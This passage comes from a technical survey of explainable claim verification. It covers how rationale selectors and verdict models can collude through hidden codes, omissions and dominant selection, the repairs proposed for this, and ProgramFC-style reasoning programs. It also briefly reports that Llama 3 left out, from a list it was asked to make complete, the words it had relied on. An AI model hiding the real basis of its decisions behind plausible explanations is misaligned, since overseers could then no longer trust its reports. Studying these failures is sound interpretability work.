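For example, the selector and predictor could divide the number of words in the selected sentence by three, with remainders of 0, 1 and 2 standing for the three verdicts. The selector then needs only one sentence with the right remainder. If all three remainders are equally common, the chance that a ten-sentence document has no such sentence is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. The code would therefore work for about 98% of these documents, even if the predictor couldn't see the sentence's position.

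A neural network is unlikely to learn that particular code, but it could learn an easier one. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest commas for one label and full stops for another, or the number of capital letters. They tested this by giving a classifier only the selected text's length and its counts of such characters. On AGNews, the classifier predicted 46.8% of the decisions made by Lei and colleagues' system, 47.7% of those made by Bastings and colleagues' system, and 43.3% of those made by FRESH. It predicted 41.4% when given counts from the full articles instead. Selection made the counts more informative on all four datasets, but always by less than seven percentage points.

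Banning some words partly prevents the selector from signalling the label through its choices. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat explanation as a signalling game in which a selector sends words from a text and a guesser predicts the label from them. To rule out what they call "trivial" codes, they banned very common words such as "the" and sent the selected words without their order. One of their tasks resembles claim verification, because the guesser always receives one sentence in full and only selected words from the other. Their ban removes the most convenient code words, but the selector can still signal with ordinary content words.

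Selected content words can convey a verdict through their usual associations, without a private code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested extracts chosen only for how strongly their words are associated with the label that a model had already predicted for a film review. With ten words per review, the EVAL-X evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call it prediction-based encoding when the selector reaches a verdict from one passage but shows another whose wording usually goes with that verdict. Suppose Crawford's page also says of a rival actress, "She married four times." The selector could reach the verdict "supported" from the list of Crawford's divorces, then give the verdict model the sentence about the rival. The verdict model would read it in the normal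 way and return "supported".

Their general definition covers this case and the position code. In the notation used here, a selection encodes information about the verdict when

p(y | c, z, the selector chose z) ≠ p(y | c, z)

So the selector's choice of this text makes some verdict more or less likely than the text alone would.

### Signals from missing text

A selector can also signal a label by leaving out evidence for all the others. If it passes on relevant sentences for "supported" and "refuted" and an irrelevant one otherwise, the verdict model can return "not enough information" by default. This is fairly benign, because a reader can also take an irrelevant sentence to mean that there was nothing better. Signaling by omission is more harmful in a two-verdict system that defaults to "refuted".

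Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give an example in which omitting a value conveys information. A café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when it is colder than 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer, so the temperature matters every day. But a system that replaces unselected values with zero can show the temperature only on cold days and let the zero mean "warm". Its explanation for every warm day would then leave out the temperature, even though the prediction depended on it.

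*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) describes an even more extreme case. Two independent numbers are each 0 or 1, and the task is to predict their sum. The selector shows the first number if both are 1, the second if exactly one of them is 1, and neither if both are 0. The sum is then always predictable, although the selector hides 62.5% of the numbers on average.

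A selector's choice can leak information about the text it leaves out. There is a proof that a selector avoids all such leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the selected content. Almost any useful claim verifier fails this condition, because whether a sentence is the best evidence in a document depends on the other sentences, so choosing the best one always reveals something about them. The condition is too strict to require for claim verification, where it is legitimate for a reader to know that the selected sentence was the closest one to the claim.

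### Word encodings computed from the whole document

In a transformer such as BERT, the numbers that represent each word also reflect the rest of the document. The standard version of BERT uses 768 numbers per word, far more than are needed to encode a verdict. If the selector passes on these numbers instead of the words, it breaks the rationale bottleneck itself, so two documents with the same displayed rationale for the same claim could still get different verdicts.

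The verdict model must therefore encode the rationale afresh from plain text, with word positions numbered from the start of the rationale. A system that calls a language model twice can have the same fault if the second call saves computation by reusing internal states stored when the model read the document. Fresh encoding prevents this leak completely, but the choice of text can still encode the verdict.

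### Leaving out what determines which evidence counts

Some information matters because it determines which other information is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal troponin level, which is a sign of heart injury, means doctors should look at images of the heart, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the heart images leaves out the troponin level that made them relevant.

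Their Lemma 2 shows that the joint training objective favours this omission. Suppose the label depends on a series of branching decisions, and each branch ends in a different set of features. One selector passes the predictor both the branching features and the final set, while another passes only the final set. Because the final set alone identifies the branch, both systems predict equally well, but the one that omits the branching features incurs a smaller penalty.

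The same thing could happen with a claim that a bridge cost $4 million. Suppose the document says that one report put the cost at $4 million and another at $6 million, and that auditors later withdrew the $6 million report. The selector uses the sentence about the auditors to choose the $4 million figure, then passes on only that figure. The verdict, "supported", is reasonable, but an editor who wanted to challenge it would need the sentence about the auditors.

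In experiments on artificial data, a branching feature mattered in every example, but L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of them, and INVASE, another jointly trained system, in 38% to 47%. In theory, neither system would ever select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute these selections to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X being allowed more features than it needed.

Language models can do this without any joint training. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment towards the film and told it to list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Asking Llama 3 for a complete list was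 not enough to get one, though newer models may do better.

### A code on FEVER

Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, provides the most direct evidence from claim verification. Her system follows the design of Paranjape and colleagues but selects words, and its verdict model doesn't automatically receive the claim, so it can read the claim's words only if the selector includes them in the rationale. Holvoet then added a training penalty for selecting any of the claim's words.

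Without the claim, the verdict model should have performed close to chance. A model trained on the documents alone got 56% of verdicts right, on test data split almost evenly between "supported" and "refuted". But the best penalised systems got 80% right when they selected 10% of the text and 78% when they selected 20%, with no words from the claim in either case. A separately trained BERT model got only 49% right from the same rationales. One of these rationales consisted of little more than "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia", repeated in various orders. Holvoet could not work out how the verdict was encoded, but thinks the mask probably carries it.

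The penalty practically forced the system to develop a code, so these results don't show how often one would arise without it. The separately trained BERT had also learned from full texts, which may have made it worse at reading fragments. However, some systems trained without the penalty selected only 2% to 4% of the claim and still got 75% to 77% of test verdicts right. A code is less useful when the verdict model always receives the claim, and it would be harder to learn when the model receives whole sentences without their positions.

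### The dominant selector

A rationale can mislead even if it is relevant and contains no hidden code for the label. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a dominant selector, which chooses a label based on one span, then gives the predictor a different span that leads to the same label. In their invented film review, the writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it chooses the negative label and gives the predictor the word "disappointed" as evidence.

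Here is how this could happen with a claim. Suppose the claim is "Mayor Holt raised bus fares", and the document contains three relevant sentences:

- Holt belongs to the Harbour Party.
- Bus fares rose by 20% during her first year in office.
- Holt said she had argued against the increase.

None of them establishes who raised the fares. But suppose most of the training claims about Harbour Party politicians were false, and the selector has learned this pattern. It selects Holt's denial, and the verdict model returns "refuted". If the document had named another party, the selector would have selected the sentence about the 20% rise, and the verdict would have been "supported".

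Relying on the denial is reasonable for the verdict model, because the selector's choice to include it makes it strong evidence. Across all documents that contain a denial like this, perhaps 55% of the claims are false. But if the selector passes on denials only when other signs already suggest "refuted", the figure might be 90% among the denials that reach the verdict model.

An editor would probably conclude that the system gives too much weight to what politicians say about themselves. That looks like an innocent mistake, and it obscures how the verdict depended on the mayor's party. Hiding the sentence's position or re-encoding it would make no difference, because the verdict model responds to the sentence's meaning.

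A selector has less room to decide the verdict when it must give a fuller rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg compare two imaginary systems that both judge a mixed review of a book holder to be positive. One shows only the word "nice", so its selector has obviously made the decision. The other shows a summary of the good and bad points, so the predictor still has something to weigh. For the claim about bus fares, a selector that had to return the best sentence for each side would have shown both the rise and the denial, though it could still have biased the result by picking a weak sentence for one side.

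### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg's solution is to reverse the order, in a design they call predict-select-verify:

1. The verdict model reads the claim and the whole document and gives a verdict, ŷ = g(c, D).
2. The selector picks a rationale z from the document.
3. The system checks that the verdict model gives the same verdict from the rationale alone, g(c, z) = ŷ.

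The verdict model must handle both full documents and short extracts, so its training includes randomly chosen extracts. The selector can't influence the verdict because the verdict comes first, and this restriction doesn't reduce accuracy. The rationale is now presented as evidence for a decision already made, and the check confirms that the verdict model treats it as evidence for that decision.

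In exchange, the design gives up the rationale bottleneck, so the verdict no longer has to come from the displayed evidence alone. CURE's after-the-fact explanations have the same limitation. In the mayor example, the verdict model could rely on her party while the selector displayed her denial, as long as the denial alone also produced "refuted".

The verdict from the rationale always matches the one from the full text, so the output is the same as that of a select-then-predict system with a completely dominant selector. The design still improves on such a system in two ways. The reader is told the true order of events, and the verdict model is trained on extracts that no selector chose, so it can't learn a private code from a selector's choices.

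The check can also be too easy to pass in claim verification. If the verdict model returns "refuted" because the claim contains "did not", almost any sentence will produce the same verdict and count as evidence. A builder should also run the verdict model on the claim alone. If that already gives ŷ, getting the same verdict from the rationale as from the full document shows very little.

Many rationales may pass, so Jacovi and Goldberg let the user ask why the system chose one label over another. An editor who expected "refuted" could mark the sentence that seems to refute the claim. If the verdict model also returns "refuted" from that sentence alone, the system searches for the smallest set of sentences that restores its original verdict when added. These sentences show what was enough to outweigh the editor's evidence. In a ten-sentence document, trying every addition to one sentence takes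 at most 511 runs of the verdict model, but the number roughly doubles with each further sentence in the document. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the method with news articles and don't measure whether it helps people.

### How far the guarantee still helps

Selected evidence can be responsible for a verdict without explaining it, just as the single pixel was responsible for the digit classifier's answers but explained none of them. The usual defence of select-then-predict is that the verdict model has no other evidence to use. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that a classifier that uses only the rationale ensures that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". This is true in the same sense as it was for the pixel, so it does not show that the selected words explain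 the classification.

The defence works best for someone who only wants to know about the claim and can judge the sentence directly. A reader who checks each rationale will also notice most codes, because the sentence won't justify the verdict. The dominant selector is harder to catch, but a careful reader could still see that the mayor's denial doesn't establish who raised the fares.

It is much weaker for someone who wants to know about the system. If the selector determines the verdict, high accuracy gives no reason to think the verdict model can assess evidence. Debugging is also harder, because a developer who sees "refuted" next to the mayor's denial would naturally retrain the verdict model to give denials less weight, and the selector would still use her party as evidence.

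## Whether the guarantee survives joint training

The rationale bottleneck provides two guarantees, and joint training can break only the second. The first is that the verdict model receives no text outside the rationale, which holds under any training objective because it follows from how the components are connected. The second, which matters more to most readers, is that the verdict is based on what the rationale means. Training can break this guarantee without changing those connections.

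Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, use "certification of exclusion" for the literal guarantee that unselected input makes no contribution to the prediction. This is slightly too strong, since unselected text can still affect which sentences the selector picks. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* goes further, saying that training the selector to help the classifier ensures that the selector picks words indicative of the correct class. But words can become indicative of a class because the selector picks them.

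### How a meaningless pattern becomes evidence

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use two probabilities to explain the problem. Y is the correct verdict, Z is the rationale and g is the selector in its current state. The verdict model should learn P(Y | Z), the probability of each verdict given the text of the rationale. But it trains only on extracts that the selector picked, so it learns P(Y | Z, g). The two probabilities differ whenever the selector's choices depend on the verdict, even if the dataset itself contains no misleading patterns.

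Suppose a training set has 100 supported and 100 refuted claims. Every document contains one sentence with a date and one with a place name, and neither has any bearing on the claim. Early in training, the selector happens to pick the date sentence for 60 of the supported claims and 40 of the refuted ones. Then

P(supported | date) = 0.5

P(supported | date, g) = 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.6

The verdict model learns to favour "supported" when it receives a date. The selector can then reduce the loss by picking dates more often for claims that look supported in the full text. If it picks dates for 90 supported and 10 refuted claims, the probability that a claim is supported given a date rises to 0.9. A date then strongly predicts "supported", even though it has no bearing on the verdict.

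Liu and colleagues tested part of this mechanism on reviews of beers' aroma. They removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so it picked a more or less random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a model trained on the full text. When the full-text model was given the same fragments, it scored about 58%. The researchers conclude that the fragments held very little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned trivial patterns.

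The gap between 95% and 58% probably overstates the problem. The full-text model had never trained on fragments, so it may have missed sentiment in them. In a similar test on beers' appearance, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reports 65.7% accuracy for a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words, 72.3% with 20%, and 87.6% with the full text.

The predictor trained on fragments also generalised poorly to new reviews, which suggests memorisation more than a code shared with the selector. A selector that picks at random has no information about the label to pass on. The experiment does show that a predictor can reach a very low training error on nearly useless extracts. In joint training, that error is the selector's only training signal about which text is useful, so when the error is low, training does little to improve the selector's choices.

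### Collapse onto trivial patterns

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses the term degeneration for a system that encodes the label in punctuation or position. Jethani and colleagues proved that such a code can be the best possible solution to the joint training objective.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, report that a jointly trained system correctly classified a review of a beer's aroma as negative. The system selected only a hyphen as its rationale, although the review complained of "stale cereal grains".

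To induce the problem deliberately, they then taught the selector to signal the label by whether it picked the first word. They began joint training once this signal was right about 75% of the time. The finished system got 87.6% of labels right on reviews of palate, but its rationales scored only 8.8 out of 100 for overlap with human ones. Without the bad start, the same design had scored 90.0% and 65.5, so the damage to the rationales barely showed in the accuracy.

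A reader would at least notice a hyphen. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe how a selector could hide the same fault:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full text.
2. If it predicts "positive", select the three most positive words in the text. If it predicts "negative", select the three most negative.
3. Train a second classifier to reproduce the first one's prediction from those three words.
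4. Train a single neural selector to imitate the first two steps, and discard the original classifier.

The selector determines the label before the second classifier reads anything, even though the finished system looks like any other select-then-predict design and its rationales look sensible. Zheng and colleagues conclude that when both components are flexible neural networks, the bottleneck alone does not make the system interpretable, and people need to understand the selector too.

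They also measured how predictable two trained selectors were. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "slice" for "piece", and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for a system like that of Bastings and colleagues and in 22.6% for one like that of Lei and colleagues. In the first system, over 70% of the changes were at words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

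This instability gives reason to doubt that a reader can infer from a few examples how the selector works. It doesn't show that the selectors were signalling anything, because a text often has several equally good words to select.

### Lock-in on a poor sentence

Joint training can also settle on bad evidence without any code. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking. Suppose a document has two sentences, A and B, and A is the better evidence. The selector passes on one of them, and the verdict model has specialised in one of them. Their example gives these losses, where lower is better:

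| | Verdict model specialised in A | Verdict model specialised in B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector passes on A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector passes on B | 20 | 2 |

If both components start with B, the loss is 2. Switching only the selector to A raises it to 10, and switching only the verdict model to A raises it to 20. Both therefore stay with B, even though switching together would lower the loss to 1.

Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Let q be the probability that the selector passes on A. The expected loss is 20 − 19q with the first verdict model and 2 + 8q with the second. Even if training always switches to the better of the two, the loss rises from 2 at q = 0 to about 7.3 at q = 2/3, then falls to 1 at q = 1. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if the verdict model is always the best possible one for the current selector, the loss is a concave function of the selection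 probabilities. This function can have local minima at several corners of the range of probabilities, and training can get stuck in the wrong one.

To induce lock-in, they first trained a predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then trained the whole system to judge palate. With 20 passes of early training, the system selected the opening sentence in every test review, although people had marked evidence there in only 0.2% of them. It still got 75.6% of labels right.

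A selector that always makes the same choice can't signal a label through that choice. The accuracy presumably came from the sentence's content, since people who like how a beer looks often like its other qualities too. So lock-in needn't break the second assurance, because the verdict can depend on what the rationale means even when the rationale is poor evidence.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor during training that reads the whole text, with each part weighted by the selector's scores. A penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs close. The selector learns through the second predictor, which reads both sentences, so it can move gradually from one to the other without being penalized. After the same bad start, A2R raised the rationale score for aroma from 11.0 to 46.3. For palate, the score was 0.6 with or without A2R.

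### Repairs that keep joint training

**A third model that reads the rest.** If the selector sends a code, the real evidence stays behind in the unselected text. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* therefore trains a third model to predict the label from the unselected words, and gives the selector a penalty when that model does too well:

penalty = max(0, loss of the main predictor − loss of the third model + h)

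The constant h sets how much worse the third model has to do. The table gives results for beers' appearance, with 10% of the words selected. In the last two rows, a separate classifier reads the full review first and gives its predicted label to the selector, which makes a code especially easy to learn.

| System | Accuracy | Selected words that people had marked |
|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 82.1% | 86.1% |
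| With the third model | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Selector given a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Selector given a predicted label, with the third model | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The third model undid nearly all the damage to the rationales and lowered accuracy by about one point. But it only checks whether the selector has left out any evidence. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector can pass on a code along with all the real evidence, such as one extra word for "positive" and two for "negative". The predictor can then use only the code, and the fuller rationale makes the fault harder to notice.

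In ordinary joint training, the predictor tends to learn faster than the selector and fits bad early selections. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate was about a fifth of the selector's. Their system, FR, uses one encoder, the network that turns words into numbers, for both components. Because the selector runs this encoder on the full text, the predictor can't easily reshape it around a few meaningless fragments.

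FR recovered from both kinds of bad start. Its rationale score was 52.9 in the palate test, where A2R scored 0.6, and 51.0 when the selector had first learned to signal with the opening word. Although the selector and predictor share parameters, the predictor runs the encoder again on the rationale instead of reusing stored results, so the bottleneck remains intact.

The researchers also prove that FR gives the same output for any two rationales containing only uninformative words. However, the proof assumes a perfectly trained system, and a word qualifies as uninformative only if it never changes the probability of any label, whatever other words are present. This definition covers the hyphen but not the strongly positive and negative words in Zheng and colleagues' example, which are informative even when the selector has already made the decision.

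Liu and colleagues train a second selector, an attacker, to find text that makes the predictor choose a wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. They then train the predictor to give every label the same probability when it receives the attacker's text, which weakens its response to the full stop.

The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary jointly trained system, but after the extra training its success rate fell to around 50%, about the level of chance. At a rationale length of 10%, the score for overlap with human rationales on beers' appearance rose from 48.8 to 57.8. Adding the attacker to FR raised that system's score from 50.8 to 57.7, so the shared encoder had apparently not fully fixed the problem. All the text experiments used a single random seed, which is a real weakness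 because jointly trained systems can vary a lot between runs.

The attacker can also select genuine evidence for the other side, such as praise in a negative review. Training then makes the predictor less confident that praise indicates a positive review. Liu and colleagues show that this confidence stays at 0.75 or higher if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

Hide&Seek (Ellinson et al., 2026) trains the selector and predictor together. It replaces each hidden value with one drawn at random from the same feature elsewhere in the data, so there are no blanks whose pattern could encode the answer. INVASE and L2X replace hidden values with zeros. In three artificial tasks where one feature determined which others mattered, Hide&Seek identified that feature in a median of 100% of cases, compared with about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X.

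Hide&Seek gives up the literal guarantee in return. Each feature gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

m · (real value) + (1 − m) · (random value)

The system reports a feature as important if m is above 0.5, so a feature with m = 0.4 counts as unimportant even though 40% of its real value reaches the predictor.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible in an ideal version, where masks are exactly 0 or 1 and replacements fit the selected values. But their argument treats the set of selected features as fixed, while a real selector chooses it after reading the input. Suppose the label is 0 or 1, and one feature is an unrelated coin toss. The selector shows the toss when it matches the label and otherwise hides it, so that a fresh toss replaces it. The value that reaches the predictor then matches the label 75% of the time, even though each value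 looks like an ordinary coin toss.

### Why separate training does not end leakage

Collusion requires the selector and the verdict model to adapt to each other, so a builder can prevent it by blocking either direction. FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, blocks feedback from the verdict model to the selector, so in the example with dates, the selector's split of 60 to 40 could never grow to 90 to 10. But the verdict model still trains on one selector's choices, so it learns P(Y | Z, g). FRESH's masks did predict the verdict model's decisions somewhat better than chance.

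REAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, prevents the verdict model from learning what a particular selector's choices mean. It trains the verdict model on random selections, with each feature kept or hidden by a coin toss. The selector then learns which features help this verdict model.

The researchers also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method but is trained jointly, so comparing it with REAL-X largely isolates the effect of joint training. On handwritten digits, REAL-X got 93.8% right and BASE-X 92.8%. When a separate evaluator received the same selected pixels, it got 86.7% right with REAL-X's selections and 56.9% with BASE-X's. The radiologists who ranked L2X's chest X-ray selections last gave REAL-X's an average rank of 1.08. The evaluator was trained on random selections, as REAL-X's own verdict model was, so that test somewhat favours REAL-X, but the radiologists' ranking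 doesn't have this problem.

Random selections make the verdict model's task harder, because it has to handle any combination of features. For text, the coin tosses also produce rationales of the wrong length. In a document of 12 sentences, they keep six on average, and only 12 of the 4,096 possible masks keep exactly one. A verdict model trained this way would almost never be trained on the one-sentence rationales it receives in use. A builder could instead draw as many random sentences as the selector will return.

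Even without joint training or a private code, the selector can exploit what the verdict model has correctly learned about language. When a document contains evidence for both verdicts, the selector can determine the outcome by passing on only one side. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations chosen with knowledge of the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is.

The evaluator based on random selections can also miss encoded predictions. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* extracted words typical of a label from film reviews, and the evaluator did not detect the encoding at any length from 10 to 100 tokens.

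Oosterhuis and colleagues say that REAL-X's random masks improve matters but leave the underlying problem in place, because the selector still reads text that it then withholds. Their own method, SUWR, removes that ability:

1. Start with nothing selected.
2. Using only the features revealed so far, decide whether to stop or which feature to reveal next.
3. Keep every revealed feature in the final selection.

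They prove that this procedure has no leakage. In a claim verifier, the selector would have to use only the claim to choose which sentence to open first. Every sentence it opened would go to the verdict model and the reader, so the rationale could become very long if the evidence is in sentence 40. Ranking the sentences with a search engine first would shorten it, but the proof would no longer apply because the ranking would depend on text that the reader never receives.

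### From beer reviews to claims

No one appears to have tested any of these repairs on claim verification.

| Repair | Data in the main tests |
|---|---|
| Third model | Beer reviews; types of relation between two things named in a sentence |
| A2R | Beer and film reviews |
| Shared encoder (FR) | Beer and hotel reviews |
| Attacker | Beer and hotel reviews; graphs |
| REAL-X | Artificial numerical data; handwritten digits; chest X-rays |
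| Hide&Seek | Artificial numerical data; credit records; handwritten digits; gene activity |

The risk extends beyond reviews, since the penalised systems that Holvoet trained on FEVER developed a code. It is less clear whether the repairs would work as well on FEVER. Many of the text results come from small recurrent networks, and the scores were much lower with BERT. On beers' appearance, again with about 10% of the text selected, ordinary joint training had a rationale score of 48.8 with a recurrent network and 20.0 with BERT. FR with the attacker scored 57.7 and 33.6 respectively.

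Some of the repairs would also need changes to work for claim verification. The third model would read the claim as well as the unselected text, so it could often predict the verdict from the claim's wording, whatever the selector did. The builder would have to compare that model's accuracy with a claim-only baseline. The penalty would also push the selector to take repeated evidence. In the Crawford document, if the selector took only "Crawford married four times", the third model could still find the list of her marriages in the unselected text.

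The attacker's training target would also have to change. Equal probabilities for every label are a reasonable target when the only text taken from a beer review is a full stop. A claim verifier should return "not enough information" when it receives an irrelevant sentence, so that verdict is the natural target for the attacker's text, unless the attacker has found genuine evidence.

Random replacements probably transfer worst. A sentence from another document would stand out beside a sentence about Joan Crawford, and the verdict model could detect the filler. A language model could write replacements that fit, but they might contain false evidence about her marriages.

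A verifier made of two prompted calls to a language model avoids joint training, because neither call adapts to the other. But if the builder fine-tunes both calls with a reward for correct verdicts, the first would learn to pick whatever quotations lead the second to the right answer, and the second would learn from the first one's choices, which is the same feedback loop that turned dates into evidence.

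## Reasoning programs written by a language model

A system can also explain a verdict by showing the procedure that produced it. It first writes a reasoning program for the claim, then an executor runs the program, and the verdict is whatever the last step returns. With P for the program and c, D and y as before:

P = planner(c)

y = execute(P, D)

The planner, which writes the program, reads the claim but not the evidence. Unlike a selector, it therefore can't base its choices on passages that it then withholds. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProgramFC, the best-known system of this kind.

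### How ProgramFC checks a claim

One example is the claim that James Cameron and the director of the film *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. A single document is unlikely to settle this, since a page about Cameron would not normally include the name or birthplace of *Interstellar*'s director.

The planner is Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on computer code. Its prompt contains a short instruction, 20 claims with hand-written programs, and the new claim. Codex continues the text by writing a program for the new claim, with no further training. Each step of the program calls one of three functions:

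- Question takes a question and returns a short answer.
- Verify takes a simple statement and returns true or false.
- Predict combines earlier results using AND, OR and NOT, and returns the verdict.

The Cameron claim takes four steps:

| Step | Call | Result | Stored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify("James Cameron was born in Canada") | True | fact_1 |
| 2 | Question("Who is the director of the film Interstellar?") | Christopher Nolan | answer_1 |
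| 3 | Verify("{answer_1} was born in Canada") | False | fact_2 |
| 4 | Predict(fact_1 and fact_2) | False | label |

Before running step 3, the executor replaces the variable {answer_1} with "Christopher Nolan". Nolan was born in London, so Verify returns false, and the AND in step 4 makes the whole claim false. A reader can see that the claim failed because of Nolan's birthplace.

Only Predict uses ordinary logic. Question and Verify prompt FLAN-T5, a general-purpose language model from Google. The prompt contains the evidence, followed by the question or the statement in the form "Is it true that ...?" The evidence is either the documents that annotators linked to the claim or ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search engine finds.

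Codex can write different programs for the same claim. ProgramFC therefore samples five, runs them all, and returns the majority verdict.

### Results in 2023 and in later reruns

HoVer sorts its claims by whether they need two, three or four reasoning steps. The table shows macro-F1 scores when the systems received the right documents.

| HoVer claims | FLAN-T5 asked directly | Codex asked directly | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | ProgramFC, one program | ProgramFC, five programs |
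|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 73.69 | 70.63 | 77.22 | 74.10 | 75.65 |
| Three steps | 65.66 | 66.46 | 65.98 | 66.13 | 68.48 |
| Four steps | 58.08 | 63.49 | 60.49 | 65.69 | 66.75 |

On four-step claims, ProgramFC scored 8.67 points higher than its FLAN-T5 model did when asked directly. Some of that gain may come from adding a second model, Codex, since Codex scored only 3.26 points lower than ProgramFC when asked directly. On two-step claims, the best system was DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that had been trained on about 885,000 examples of simpler claims and similar tasks.

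Programs helped small models most. On four-step claims, the 80-million-parameter version of FLAN-T5 did about as well running programs as the 11-billion-parameter version did when asked directly. Programs also improved the search for evidence. The Cameron claim doesn't contain Nolan's name, so a search based on its wording could easily miss his page, but step 3 searches for him by name. On four-step claims, searching step by step found 37.1% more of the right paragraphs. However, running programs took four to five times as long as asking FLAN-T5 directly.

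Later studies reran ProgramFC with other models and didn't always find the advantage. *GraphCheck* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) kept FLAN-T5 for the functions but used GPT-4o as the planner, and mixed the right documents with others from a search. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two other models. Each cell below gives the score for asking directly, then the score for ProgramFC.

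| Comparison | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and Lee, FLAN-T5, macro-F1 | 77.59 → 70.73 | 66.82 → 65.50 | 63.22 → 63.79 |
| Bu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, accuracy | 56.29 → 64.76 | 57.60 → 62.85 | 48.28 → 59.45 |
| Bu and colleagues, GPT-3.5, accuracy | 72.56 → 66.84 | 61.70 → 55.35 | 59.57 → 52.60 |

Programs raised the scores of the model that did badly when asked directly and mostly lowered those of the others. This makes sense if splitting a claim helps a model that can't handle it whole, but each step adds a chance of error. The strongest current models are far more capable than any of these, so accuracy is probably no longer a good reason to use a program, and the explanation it provides is a better one.

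### What caused 300 wrong verdicts

Pan and colleagues had annotators examine 300 claims on which ProgramFC was wrong, 100 for each number of steps.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty program | 29% | 38% | 77% |
| Correct program, but a function returned a wrong result | 71% | 62% | 23% |

Every program was valid code, so the faults were in what the programs checked. Most of the faulty four-step programs had the wrong overall structure. One claim was that Emery, a ghost town, is near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up which city is near Emery and then checked whether that city was near the city by the turnpike, instead of checking whether Emery itself was.

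Another claim was that two films "are not both documentaries about food". The program checked whether each film was a documentary about food and joined the results with AND, but left out the NOT. The verdict would have been wrong even if every function had worked correctly.

A reader can spot both mistakes by comparing the program with the claim, without reading any documents. This is an advantage over a sentence-based rationale, and it is greatest on long claims, where planning fails most often.

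HoVer claims mostly spell out the steps needed to check them. But to check the claim that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop, the planner has to infer that it should compare when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. Codex struggled to write correct programs for claims like this.

The audit also covers only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how often a bad program or a wrong answer still led to a correct verdict. If Question had returned Steven Spielberg as the director of *Interstellar*, the program would still have correctly rejected the claim, because he was born in Ohio. Such lucky verdicts are common for false claims when a program joins its checks with AND, because one failed check is enough to reject the claim. The same rule can also reject true claims by mistake. If each of four checks wrongly fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, a true claim passes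 only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time.

Like other systems with only two verdicts, ProgramFC can label a claim as refuted when evidence is merely missing. If Verify could also return "unknown", Predict could return "not enough information" when an AND has at least one unknown result and no false ones.

### What happens inside a step

A reasoning program is a faithful record of the order of the steps and how their results were combined, because the executor followed the program exactly. It shows much less about why each step returned its result.

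Each call to Verify is a small claim verifier with no rationale bottleneck. FLAN-T5 reads all the evidence in its prompt and returns a single word. When it returns false for "Christopher Nolan was born in Canada", the reader can't tell which sentence, if any, led to that answer. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a case where the verifier took a mention of a fellowship as evidence that someone had attended an institution. If a program made the same mistake, the reader would see only the answer "true".

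The answer may also come from the model's memory instead of the evidence, and the program can look identical either way. When Pan and colleagues ran ProgramFC with no documents, the functions still returned answers. The verdicts were poor, with a macro-F1 of 52.88 on four-step claims, but a stronger model would have memorized more facts.

Some steps are unnecessarily opaque. For example, one of the hand-written programs in the Codex prompt checks whether the mathematician Vladimir Arnold died after Georg Cantor. Two Question calls fetch the dates of death, and a Verify call then uses FLAN-T5 to judge whether one is after the other. Ordinary code can compare dates without error, and systems with fixed execution rules use code for such steps.

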